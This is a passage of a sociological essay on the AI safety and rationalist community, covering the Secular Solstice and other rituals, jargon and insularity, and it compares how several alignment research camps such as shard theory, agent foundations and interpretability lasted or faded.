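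In Collins's account, people first meet, and the meeting gives a symbol its emotional force, but in this community strangers in different cities had learned the same vocabulary from essays and admired the same writer before they met. Even the community's ceremonies can affect people who do not attend. One person who had read only the booklet for the first Secular Solstice, a winter gathering described below, reported becoming increasingly sad until the mood turned and the ending brought hope.

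A defender of Collins could reply that people first met the symbols in print and later recharged them at meetings. The essays gave readers something to talk about, and they soon went to some trouble to do so in person. This is plausible, and it resembles the earlier conclusion about Spinoza and Aristotle, whose texts survived after their circles ended, until new circles took them up. But the reply gives up part of the theory, because if print can create a symbol that people care about, gatherings are needed only to maintain it.

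Selection is also a good explanation here. People who finished several hundred pages of essays on reasoning probably had a good deal in common. A blog can reach such people across the world far more easily than an office can. They might then have become friends in person without the meetings making them any more loyal to the ideas.

In *aog's Shortform*, the LessWrong user aog similarly suspects that people's views on highly capable AI now spread more through social networks and popular writing than through independent reasoning. In this account, new worldviews usually come from "intellectual scenes", in which a few thinkers produce ideas and a larger group develops them. Shared spaces help a scene, but one can exist without a central hub.

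An online group can also reproduce some of the ingredients of a ritual. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. This standard creates a barrier to outsiders, and a long discussion thread gives participants a common focus. Members are not physically together and lack the quick rhythm of conversation, but they reply to one another and can see others doing the same.

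The forums might also show whether symbols fade when meetings stop. *From Paperclips to Bombs* used computer-assisted classification to compare how LessWrong users wrote about AI risk before and after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Somebody could use the same method to track the vocabulary of a single research agenda before and after its members lost their meeting place. The Lightcone Offices would be a poor first case because they closed ten days after GPT-4 came out, and the new model also changed what people were talking about.

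### A ceremony designed on purpose

The community's most obvious ritual is the Secular Solstice, which Raymond Arnold created in 2011. Arnold, a former Catholic who became a humanist, told Religion News Service that the rationalist community had "radically expanded my sense of how much sacredness I could feel". His remark fits Durkheim's argument that people's sense of the sacred comes from group life.

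At the first Secular Solstice, about 20 friends sang in a living room lit by oil lamps, LEDs and toy lightsabers. They put out the lights one by one while telling stories about a universe that does not care about people. After putting out the last candle, they sat together in the dark, then relit everything while singing about the future. According to the event's website, 50 people came the next year, some from San Francisco and Boston, and 150 the year after.

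On 6 December 2025 the Bay Area solstice ceremony filled a 490-seat theatre near the university in Berkeley. Others took place in New York, Britain, New Zealand and Russia. Lighthaven stayed open to visitors that month, according to *Solstice Season 2025* (2025), so the Bay Area ceremony also brought people to the hub.

The Solstice's design closely matches three of Collins's four ingredients. Everyone is in one room, looks at the same shrinking light and sings in time. The fourth ingredient, a barrier to outsiders, is weak. In *Solstice, Then And Now*, Werbos began a speech to one audience by asking who had never been before and welcoming them. The Solstice resembles the megachurches in welcoming newcomers.

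Solstice organisers know that they are working on people's emotions. Speyer (2024) writes in *What is Solstice?* that the aim is to match the emotional weight of religious gatherings "without compromising on truth", and that the result shows this is possible. The organiser of the 2025 Berkeley event wanted to face a "darker darkness" than earlier large ceremonies had. Afterwards, in *Follow Through on Bay Solstice* (2025), the organiser asked for feedback, especially from people who had felt alienated or had left feeling worse, and included a question for people who had decided not to come. Few organisers ask that question, though the answers would show whom a successful ritual puts off.

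A ceremony can also work at a much smaller scale. *Retrospective on Copenhagen Secular Solstice 2025* describes one held around a table for twelve people, nine of them regulars, who were asked to put in unusual effort. The host thought this worked because they knew the crowd and had prepared very well. By Collins's reasoning, the regulars may keep up the symbols for longer than the 490 in the theatre, if they keep meeting during the year.

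Some members objected from the start. Readers of an early account were uneasy that the first ceremony included readings from Yudkowsky's essays, and one wrote that this set off their "cult sensors". Another pointed out that anyone who skipped the ritual and came to the next day's meetup would find that the others had bonded without them. Arnold later recalled that some people were unhappy enough to leave, while others were worried at first but changed their minds after attending. Arnold knew of fewer than ten in each group.

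These objections reflect the group's morality, since rationalists prize independent judgement and treating an essay as scripture violates that value. Members can be loyal to a founder and embarrassed by signs of that loyalty. They also defend the ceremony's content. When somebody proposed making the Solstice friendlier to religion and using it to teach humility and acceptance, a reply in *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* called the change "antithetical" to one of the event's core purposes.

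The Solstice is a symbol of the rationalist community, which is much larger than any alignment camp and includes people who have nothing to do with AI. Researchers from rival camps can sing the same songs there. If the ceremony strengthens any bond, it is probably the one they share as rationalists, and that bond might make it easier for them to switch camps.

### Words that mark who belongs

Jargon marks membership more often than any ceremony, because people use it every day. One example is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Quoting a number saves time between people who have discussed the subject before, and it shows that the speaker knows the custom. But people outside the field now use the term too, so it is no longer a strong sign of who belongs. Hendrix recounts that Senator Chuck Schumer asked each participant at a forum on AI for their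 p(doom).

Founders' names are used in a similar way. One Berkeley newcomer hoped to find the next Yudkowsky or Christiano but had read little of Yudkowsky's work. Deference to such people seems common enough for researchers to guard against it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts, asked them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. The interviews suggested that the field is more divided than outsiders might think.

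### The argument over the village and the mission

In a 2019 essay addressed mainly to rationalists in Berkeley, Arnold described two reasons for living there. Some people had come for what Arnold called the mission of helping humanity flourish, which in Berkeley largely meant reducing existential risk. Others had come for the village, a community of a few hundred people who look after one another and meet by chance on the way to the shops.

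Arnold thought the two had become confused. Everyone seemed to stand on a single status ladder, from newcomers without friends up to people who advised billionaires. Being good at organising dinners or helping neighbours counted for little on it. Arnold wanted the village to have its own standards and honours, and to exclude some people because it could not take care of everybody.

The essay includes an account of why groups last that is close to Collins's. Arnold had watched several communities of former believers try to create a church without God and fail. They had not selected people who got on especially well, and they had no shared mythology or interesting activities. Berkeley had a mythology and a mission. But Arnold, whose sympathies were with ritual, also gave the money explanation for why the village could not move somewhere cheaper. Arnold thought the larger organisations had to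 be near Silicon Valley's donors and the smaller ones had to be near the larger ones.

The replies raised problems for any deliberate attempt to build cohesion. One reader thought Arnold had mistakenly looked only at settlements that survived. Most settlements in history were temporary, such as mining towns and garrisons, the reader argued, and the villages that lasted had several industries, whereas Berkeley's rationalists depended on technology and the mission. Another feared that people who get their income from a mission come to see criticism of it as an attack on their livelihood, and that tying their homes and families to it would make this worse.

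A third reader quoted the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, who argued that it is dangerous to form a coalition around factual claims. A political party united by supernatural beliefs can change its mind about economics without anybody seeming disloyal. If a scientific claim unites the members, anyone who doubts it because of new evidence looks like a traitor and may lose friends and job offers. Tooby was making a general argument, not reporting a finding about AI safety, but it gives a reason to worry about alignment camps, whose members are united by claims about AI that new models may prove wrong.

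One participant had already given up on Berkeley as a village, and had written twenty pages about its problems to share privately. Others disagreed about when closeness becomes dangerous. Some members had condemned both the Solstice and Dragon Army, a proposal for a strictly run shared house, saying that only a cult would organise them. One commenter thought they were overreacting, and expected people to get used to such experiments, as most had got used to the Solstice.

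### A divide between fields

The largest body of data on insularity concerns AI safety and the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination by systems already in use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 papers, by 20,690 authors, that contained at least one of 216 typical terms and that a language model judged relevant. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed according to the terms in their papers, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

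Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of links between co-authors joined people in the same field, significantly more than in networks with shuffled labels or randomly rewired links. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. Without the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links within a field rose to 90.7%.

Researchers in any two specialties mostly write with colleagues who share their methods, so the 83.1% figure would be easier to interpret if compared with that of another pair of neighbouring fields. The field labels are also rough, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. This suggests that the fields overlap more in subject than in co-authorship.

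The main limitation for studying alignment camps is that the data measure a split between fields. A theorist who describes agents mathematically and an engineer who studies the inside of neural networks both count as safety researchers, even if they have never agreed with each other. The study also left out preprints, and much alignment research appears only as preprints or forum posts. Roytburg and Miller have published their data, so another researcher could relabel the safety papers by agenda and look for camps within the field.

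Other work suggests that the division is partly one of training. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with a technical focus collaborated across disciplines less often and tended to place less value on research with human participants. Most of the sample came from a conference intended to bring the two fields together, so the survey may well understate the distance between them. However, researchers who are insular in one direction can have close ties in another. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, describes safety researchers with mixed credentials who link universities to companies.

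### The case that closeness narrows thought

Transformer, a publication that covers AI, argues that funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings create a bubble in which "groupthink may be mistaken for truth". It also reports that research is concentrated in a few clusters and that some outsiders distrust the whole field. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of both Transformer and the field, so this criticism came from within the group it funds.

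Much of the case that the field is insular rests on interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for one branch of it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Language-processing researchers complained that newcomers to this branch reinvented existing methods. But Transformer also notes that Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of this work. It did so openly, which suggests that people in the field could question a favoured idea.

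The computer scientist David Krueger listed three reasons that alignment researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The first reason is a clear example of insularity. A successful hub would be expected to produce it, since people who can talk to good colleagues at lunch have less need of anonymous reviewers.

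*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a pilot check of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations at some length, and none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. Because the sample was small and only one person coded it, the true share with such a replication or audit could be as high as 28%. Even so, these researchers doubt their own work in public, but outsiders seldom test it. Their openness resembles that of the ecologists in Hackett and colleagues' account, who criticised one another freely once they trusted each other.

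A month-long camp at Lighthaven in July 2026 shows how agreement can spread even when the hosts try to prevent it. Nearly 60 makers of short videos lived there for free and had to post every day on any subject they liked. One organiser told Transformer that a programme becomes an indoctrination camp by accident unless its organisers try hard to avoid it. This organiser would have encouraged videos arguing against taking extinction risk seriously. The reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and saw none that did this, but saw many posters from the camp at a protest against the AI race.

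Collins would point to the fellows' evenings together and their shared daily deadline. But two organisers chose nearly all the fellows, using a deliberately off-putting application form, and almost everyone the reporter asked had applied because they admired one of the two. The other organiser admitted that people have a reason to agree with hosts they think are cool. Many fellows also posted about other subjects, and those who didn't object to an idea may not have believed it.

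### Why the field built its own institutions

One defence of the field's insularity is that outsiders caused much of it in the early years. Until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", Krueger told Transformer. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Public agencies had little interest in funding the work, so its supporters had to find donors, train newcomers and publish on their own. Stigma may also have strengthened the group, as Simmel thought an enemy does, whether or not its meetings went well.

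Speed is another part of the defence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science also works badly, since reviewers are unpaid and some hand the job to a chatbot. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it is much easier to take on somebody familiar than to vet a stranger from the internet. The search-cost argument applies here too, and it explains how a group can become closed without anyone wanting to keep people out.

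The argument from stigma was stronger ten years ago. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in university departments, and applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. A field that can fill its programmes many times over has less need to protect itself from ridicule. Researchers may still have good reasons to publish quickly, but they can send a preprint to a sceptic after posting it.

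Insiders also point out that they criticise one another constantly. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom on Practical Sociological Questions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises readers to put little trust in the movement's leaders, in LessWrong or in the forum itself. This post and the disagreements in the 17 interviews are good evidence against the crudest charge of groupthink. They are weaker evidence against insularity, because in Collins's theory a lively dispute binds a circle together so long as everyone in it is arguing about the same question. People can disagree for years about how to align a superintelligent machine and seldom speak to anyone who thinks that is the wrong question.

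## Which alignment camps lasted and which faded

Researchers who disagree about how to align a superintelligent machine have often shared the same few buildings and donors, yet some of their camps grew while others broke up. Five groups left enough of a public record to compare where their members worked, which meetings they held regularly, who led and funded them, and what state they were in by 2026. Four are alignment camps. The fifth, the Future of Humanity Institute, had no single agenda, but it is the oldest group in the field to have lost its building.

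Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series, is the best available guide to the size of each camp. It sorts about 800 links, mostly papers and posts from the year to 30 November 2025, into roughly 70 agendas and estimates how many people worked on many of them. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry. In Shallow Review's *Methodology*, they warn that a person or a paper can appear under several agendas, and that an omission is not strong evidence against anyone's relevance. Some of the estimates run from 10 to 100 people, so they can distinguish a camp of five from a camp of 150, but not much more.

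### Shard theory

According to shard theory, rewards build up many separate influences on the decisions of a person or an AI system, rather than one overall goal. Each influence, called a shard, becomes active in particular situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone whose friend smiles at their joke. The smile is a reward that strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, and the person gradually acquires a shard that is active around friends.

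Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. In the summer of 2022, Pope and two others formed the core of Team Shard, a group within MATS, and shard theory teams worked at the Lightcone Offices. In a status report that August, Team Shard jokingly called itself a "nebulous alignment research collective" with tendrils all over Berkeley, and said people spoke its name in hushed and mildly confused tones. Ben Pace had hoped to see more in-jokes of this kind at the offices.

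The team's customs outlasted the office. Turner and Cloud, who run Team Shard as a MATS research stream, describe a weekly in-person lunch and weekly meetings of about 45 minutes between Turner and each fellow. In the summer of 2025, the team also lifted weights together every Wednesday and Thursday. Anyone can buy a Team Shard shirt, but only members can have a coloured one. The team fits Collins's theory closely, with regular meetings, a barrier to outsiders, a shared physical rhythm and an object that marks who belongs. One former member credits the team with giving them the confidence to work in AI safety full-time, though this account comes from a page that recruits new fellows, so it shows the effect at its best.

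Shard theory has done less well than the team. MATS's *Team Shard* still invites theory-minded fellows to help put it into mathematical form, but the stream's best-known results are practical methods. One is the steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity while it runs to change its behaviour. Another is gradient routing, which confines what a model learns to chosen parts of the network. Shallow Review's data has no entry for shard theory under training methods, interpretability or theory, but it has one for activation engineering, the wider field that includes steering vectors, with 15 papers and an estimated 20 to 100 people.

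Shard theory is the clearest case of a camp that dissolved because others absorbed its ideas. MATS credits the theory with helping to produce steering vectors, though that claim comes from the people who held the theory, and others might have found the method without it. Either way, people can now use steering vectors without believing in shards or even having heard of them.

Hiring also scattered the members. Anthropic hired Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, Redwood Research hired Luke Marks, and Lisa Thiergart became a research lead at MIRI. Cloud still helps run the stream, so a job elsewhere doesn't always end a person's tie to the group. But most people work on their employer's problems, and no AI company has a shard theory team. People still debate the theory. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* starts from nine theses that another writer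 attributed to the camp, including the claim that changing the reward schedule can reliably shape a system's final values.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the search for a mathematical theory of what an agent is and how it reasons, chooses and changes itself. Its supporters think engineers need such a theory to predict how a superintelligent system would behave in untested situations.

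The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this work its focus from 2013, according to its own history of its strategy. MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with its agent foundations team. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but they had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it raise its own money while MIRI handled the accounts, but decided against both.

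In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of work for over a month and had no funding yet. Discussions about the team's future, then grant applications and a job search, had taken up much of the year's research time.

In 2026, after the camp's apparent end, several of its members were working together again. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Gillen himself as the first members of a team at Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research. Demski and Garrabrant had been on the MIRI team, and the new team intends to continue "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team". The gap was about two years, roughly how long Collins thought religious beliefs take to fall off drastically once people stop attending.

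They still met at conferences. Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, held its first conference in the summer of 2024, just as the MIRI team was breaking up. Iliad's *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* invited 150 to 200 people to a third one at Lighthaven from 3 to 7 August 2026, with free tickets and sessions proposed and led by participants. A smaller series covers only agent foundations. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, planned its third meeting for March 2026, with about 35 people spending five days at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. David Udell had earlier belonged to Team Shard.

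Five days with 35 people who care about the same problems would fit Collins's theory well, as long as they also discussed their work between gatherings. These researchers kept working. The 2025 review lists a paper by Eisenstat on a theory of concepts called condensation, a discussion of it by Demski, and work by Garrabrant and colleagues on causality. The new team plans to build on condensation. Their continued work fits Collins's other suggestion, that a doctrine lasts when it leaves its followers interesting problems, at least as well as it fits an explanation based on conferences. Gillen gives both curiosity and the danger from AI as reasons for doing the research.

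Gillen agrees with much of the case for abandoning the work. Gillen writes that most AI safety research, including this work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying or stopping the race toward it is generally a higher priority. Soares and Yudkowsky concluded that MIRI should do something else, while Gillen's team chose to keep "chipping away". They viewed the arguments similarly enough that their different choices probably came from what each finds absorbing, who their colleagues are, or who will fund them. The reunion announcement could not include former colleagues who had moved on for good, so it doesn't show how many there were.

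### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that Sumio Watanabe founded, uses geometry to explain which solutions a learning system settles on and how complex they are. Developmental interpretability applies it to neural networks by looking for phase transitions, the points in training when new internal structure forms.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, established the agenda. In October 2023 its supporters launched Timaeus, a research organisation without a central office. They worked together mainly online, through seminars and a Discord server. Between June and November that year they also held or planned a conference in Berkeley, a retreat in Amsterdam, a hackathon in Melbourne and another conference in Oxford. Like Lighthaven's events, these meetings came close to Durkheim's rhythm.

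Ties made in person helped to start this remote organisation. Jesse Hoogland, its executive director, had been a MATS fellow under Evan Hubinger. Hubinger and MATS's Ryan Kidd then became two of the main donors behind its first grant, $142,000 through Manifund. A mentor who has watched someone work for months has good information about them, so the grant could reflect how much easier it is to evaluate a known person, rather than loyalty.

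The early agenda could easily have failed. Timaeus acknowledged that nobody knew how common phase transitions were or whether they made a good target for alignment work. A reader who asked whether they had been shown to happen outside toy networks was told that nobody had yet shown this for one important kind. A year and a half later, Timaeus reported that small language models learn in distinct stages, which its methods could detect even when the model's error rate did not reveal them. It had also made the methods work on models with billions of parameters. Over the same period, its staff grew from four to eight, and its budget rose from $145,000 to about $2.5 million for 2025.

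Results came before most of the money, although the first grants helped pay for them. Funding was still insecure in January 2026, when a job advert for Timaeus tied new posts to grants lasting six months to a year. The organisation was still remote-first, with hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London for people who preferred to work alongside others. Staff had two or three hours of scheduled meetings a week and went on a retreat twice a year. The camp grew even though, under both the ritual and the money explanations, so little shared time and such short contracts should have made it fragile.

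### Theorists move into one building

In June 2026, Timaeus and researchers from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute formed Resolution. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch under the group's first name, Sequent. The founders wanted a large in-person presence in Berkeley, with some staff working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere, and hoped to have 40 to 80 people within two years.

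In its launch announcement, Resolution argues that science moves fastest when very talented people are "in the same building, talking regularly". It reasons that if superintelligence arrives in three years, groups that share ideas weekly will have about 150 exchanges before then, compared with six for groups that share them every six months. The founders also expected a single large organisation to find it easier to raise money and to meet the security standards that AI companies may demand before sharing their best models, but they don't mention morale or loyalty.

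Their main example of the benefits is the earlier collaboration between Timaeus and the UK team, which began while Timaeus was a distributed organisation. The two groups worked well enough at a distance to want to share an office. In this case cohesion came before the shared office, whereas people usually claim that hubs create cohesion.

Resolution plans to keep its camps separate by giving each research director wide control over a team's direction, hiring and culture. The agent foundations researchers also chose to keep some distance, and Gillen wrote that joining was not "a moral or technical endorsement" of everything else there. Resolution will test Collins's expectation that mixing camps weakens them, but a change in the camps' loyalties would be hard to attribute to the building because their income changed at the same time. In July Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient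 Giving, its only funder at the start. Of this, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it the organisation's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety (Pirate Wires, 2026).

### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer neural networks by breaking them into parts, working out what each part computes, and testing their answer by changing that part. One large branch, sparse coding, includes the sparse autoencoders that Hoagy Cunningham started working on in London.

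No single hub holds this camp together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have interpretability teams, and others work in universities, in small organisations or alone. The 2025 review lists 33 papers and an estimated 100 to 200 people under reverse engineering, and 44 papers and 50 to 100 people under sparse coding. These counts may overlap. The review lists the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly".

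This makes it the most successful of the five groups by size, and also the most dispersed. But the camp consists partly of company teams whose members see one another at work. The review describes Anthropic's work on circuits, the small sub-networks that carry out particular tasks, as a very coherent agenda. Colleagues there share an employer, access to the same models and a leader, Chris Olah, who helped to found the subject, and any of these could explain the coherence.

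The camp is also dividing as it grows. In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and deprioritized research on them. Neel Nanda and his DeepMind colleagues then proposed a "pragmatic" approach, which Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes as applying light tools to concrete safety problems rather than trying to fully reverse-engineer a model. The 2025 review divides interpretability into 14 agendas, although that number depends on how its compilers chose to separate them.

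Collins found that schools of philosophy tend to split when they are expanding and merge when they are declining. Interpretability fits the pattern for splitting. Resolution doesn't fit the pattern for merging well, since Timaeus was growing when it merged.

Hiring by AI companies had opposite effects on the interpretability and shard theory camps. Anthropic pays people to do interpretability, so each of those hires adds to the camp. A member of Team Shard who takes a job at Anthropic usually joins somebody else's agenda. The number of members a company has hired is therefore a poor measure of whether a camp is fading without a record of what they were hired to do.

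### The Future of Humanity Institute

Under Nick Bostrom, the Future of Humanity Institute gave researchers in several disciplines one home in Oxford.

The institute was in trouble well before it closed in April 2024. In January 2023, in messages that Lightcone published about its own closure, Pace listed the institute, MIRI and CFAR among projects that Pace admired and that seemed "to have closed down or been unsupported". The philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising, so a willing donor could not have fixed the problem. No newcomers arrived to replace the people who left, and a group in that position will shrink however good its meetings are.

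When the institute closed, its remaining members lost their shared workplace and their common employer at the same time, so the case cannot show which loss mattered more. A list of former members with their later research topics and co-authors would show whether they kept working with one another as well as on the same questions.

The institute's vocabulary has clearly lasted. Lightcone treated work on "x-risk reduction" as a reason to invite someone to its offices, and in 2026 Gillen mentioned "the x-risk motivation" without explaining that "x-risk" means existential risk. The whole field has absorbed the institute's central idea, and using the term "x-risk" no longer marks anyone as part of a group in Oxford.

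### Four tenants of one office

FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices at the Lightcone Offices, and the shard theory teams worked there too. These groups can be compared because they had the same city, hosts and lunches during the same years.

FAR did best, going on to run its own office, FAR.Labs, and now holding workshops in several countries. FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a March event with more than 200 researchers, policymakers and industry experts. The series moved to Seoul in July, after earlier workshops in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans, San Francisco and London, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop, stayed small. In June 2024 it was raising its own restricted funds under MIRI's sponsorship, an arrangement MIRI decided not to offer its agent foundations team,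 and in 2026 Mox listed it as a partner. Accounts of the office's closure do not follow Encultured beyond March 2023, so it counts here as neither lasting nor faded.

Pace thought the shard theory teams had the most spirit, but they had no organisation of their own. The tenants shared an office and had different fates, so the office alone cannot explain the outcomes. FAR had staff, a legal identity and a budget, which let it rent another building. Team Shard depended on MATS for new members in each cohort.

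This comparison fits the theory poorly if we measure whether an agenda lasted, because the tenants who invested most in one another saw their theory fade as a separate programme. It fits better if we measure whether the group lasted, since Team Shard still has its name, its lunches and its shirts. Pace did not report how lively FAR's meetings were, so we can't say that livelier groups were less likely to survive. FAR and AI Impacts are also employers rather than alignment camps, and an employer can last for decades while its staff and research change completely.

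### When a leader leaves

OpenAI set up a Superalignment team in 2023 to try to solve the alignment problem in four years. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, so the departures may have been more a result of the company's priorities than the cause of the team's end. At the end of 2025, Arb Research found no named successor at OpenAI. By then Leike was leading a safety team at Anthropic.

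In the same spring, Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The Alignment Research Center continued his line of research, seeking formal explanations of a network's behaviour that can predict when an unfamiliar input would make it act dangerously. The 2025 review lists five papers and between one and ten people for this agenda, and Resolution wrote in 2026 that the centre was expanding. The centre controlled its own budget and still had a defined problem to work on, whereas the OpenAI team could not continue without its employer's computers.

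### The five points side by side

| Group | Where members worked | Regular meetings | Who led | Who paid | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Lightcone Offices, then MATS in the Bay Area | Weekly lunches and individual meetings, later weightlifting | Turner and Pope, later Turner and Cloud | MATS and its donors | A training stream keeps the name; others use its methods |
| Agent foundations | MIRI until 2024, then scattered, now Resolution | Two conference series | Soares and Yudkowsky as sponsors, now a team of five | MIRI, now Coefficient Giving through Resolution | Small, hiring, with its old vocabulary intact |
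| Singular learning theory | Mostly remote, now Resolution | Online seminars, workshops, staff retreats | Murfet and Hoogland | Manifund donors, other grants, now Coefficient Giving | Part of a large new organisation |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Companies, universities and online | Meetings within each team | Several people, including Olah and Nanda | AI companies, universities and charities | Very large and dividing |
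| Future of Humanity Institute | One institute in Oxford | Daily contact among colleagues | Bostrom | Donors, through the university | Closed; its main term is in general use |

In the table, where a camp was based is a poor predictor of whether it lasted. Agent foundations and singular learning theory both survived periods without a shared office, while the Oxford institute closed after nineteen years in one city. Regular meetings are a slightly better predictor, since all three camps with a clear research programme in 2026 have them. But the Oxford institute had them too, and Team Shard has the most elaborate customs in the table.

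The sharpest breaks came when somebody outside the group decided to end its support. MIRI's leaders did this to the agent foundations team, and Oxford's philosophy faculty did it to the Future of Humanity Institute. OpenAI did much the same to its Superalignment team. There is no public sign that members of any of these groups had lost enthusiasm first. Ritual may explain more about what people do after such a break, when nobody is paying them to stay together. The agent foundations researchers returned to the same problems, and some to the same colleagues. That supports the theory, but a shared fascination with the mathematics would also have brought them back.

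### How little a handful of cases can prove

Even a clearer pattern in the table would prove very little. Suppose a better study compared five co-located camps with five dispersed ones, and four of the co-located camps lasted but only one of the dispersed camps did. Even that difference in survival rates, 80% against 20%, would be weak evidence.

If place made no difference, the five survivors would be a random draw from the ten camps, and there are 252 possible draws. In 25 of them, four survivors are co-located and one is dispersed (five ways to choose the four, times five ways to choose the one). In one more, all five are co-located. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of co-location in 26 of the 252 draws, or about 10% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Counting equally large gaps in favour of dispersed camps raises the figure to about 21%. Researchers usually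 look for a figure below 5%.

With only five cases, no result could reach that standard. If three camps were co-located and two dispersed, and all the co-located ones lasted while both dispersed ones faded, this perfect split would still happen by chance one time in ten.

The result also depends on how we classify each case. Shard theory could be counted either way, since its team has lasted but the theory has faded. Mechanistic interpretability is dispersed as a camp, but many of its members share an office with their closest colleagues. In the imaginary study, moving one co-located camp from "lasted" to "faded" would raise the figure from 10% to 26%.

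The real cases also aren't independent of one another, although the test assumes they are. Resolution now employs people from two of the five camps. ILIAD conferences cover both camps' subjects, and one of the organisers, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, was on the founding team at Timaeus. Gietelink Oldenziel also describes an Iliad training cohort that met at LISA in April 2026. When the same few people, funders and venues appear in several cases, those cases provide less evidence than their number suggests.

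More camps would help considerably. If eight of ten co-located camps lasted and two of ten dispersed ones did, a gap that large in that direction would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The yearly reviews could supply the list, since they describe dozens of agendas and keep a "graveyard" of those known to be inactive. For every agenda in the 2023 edition, one person could record where its members worked, and another, who had not seen those records, could judge its state in 2026. The list would still miss camps that never published anything, but it would include many whose history nobody has written, and those are the most likely to show whether meeting in person made a difference.
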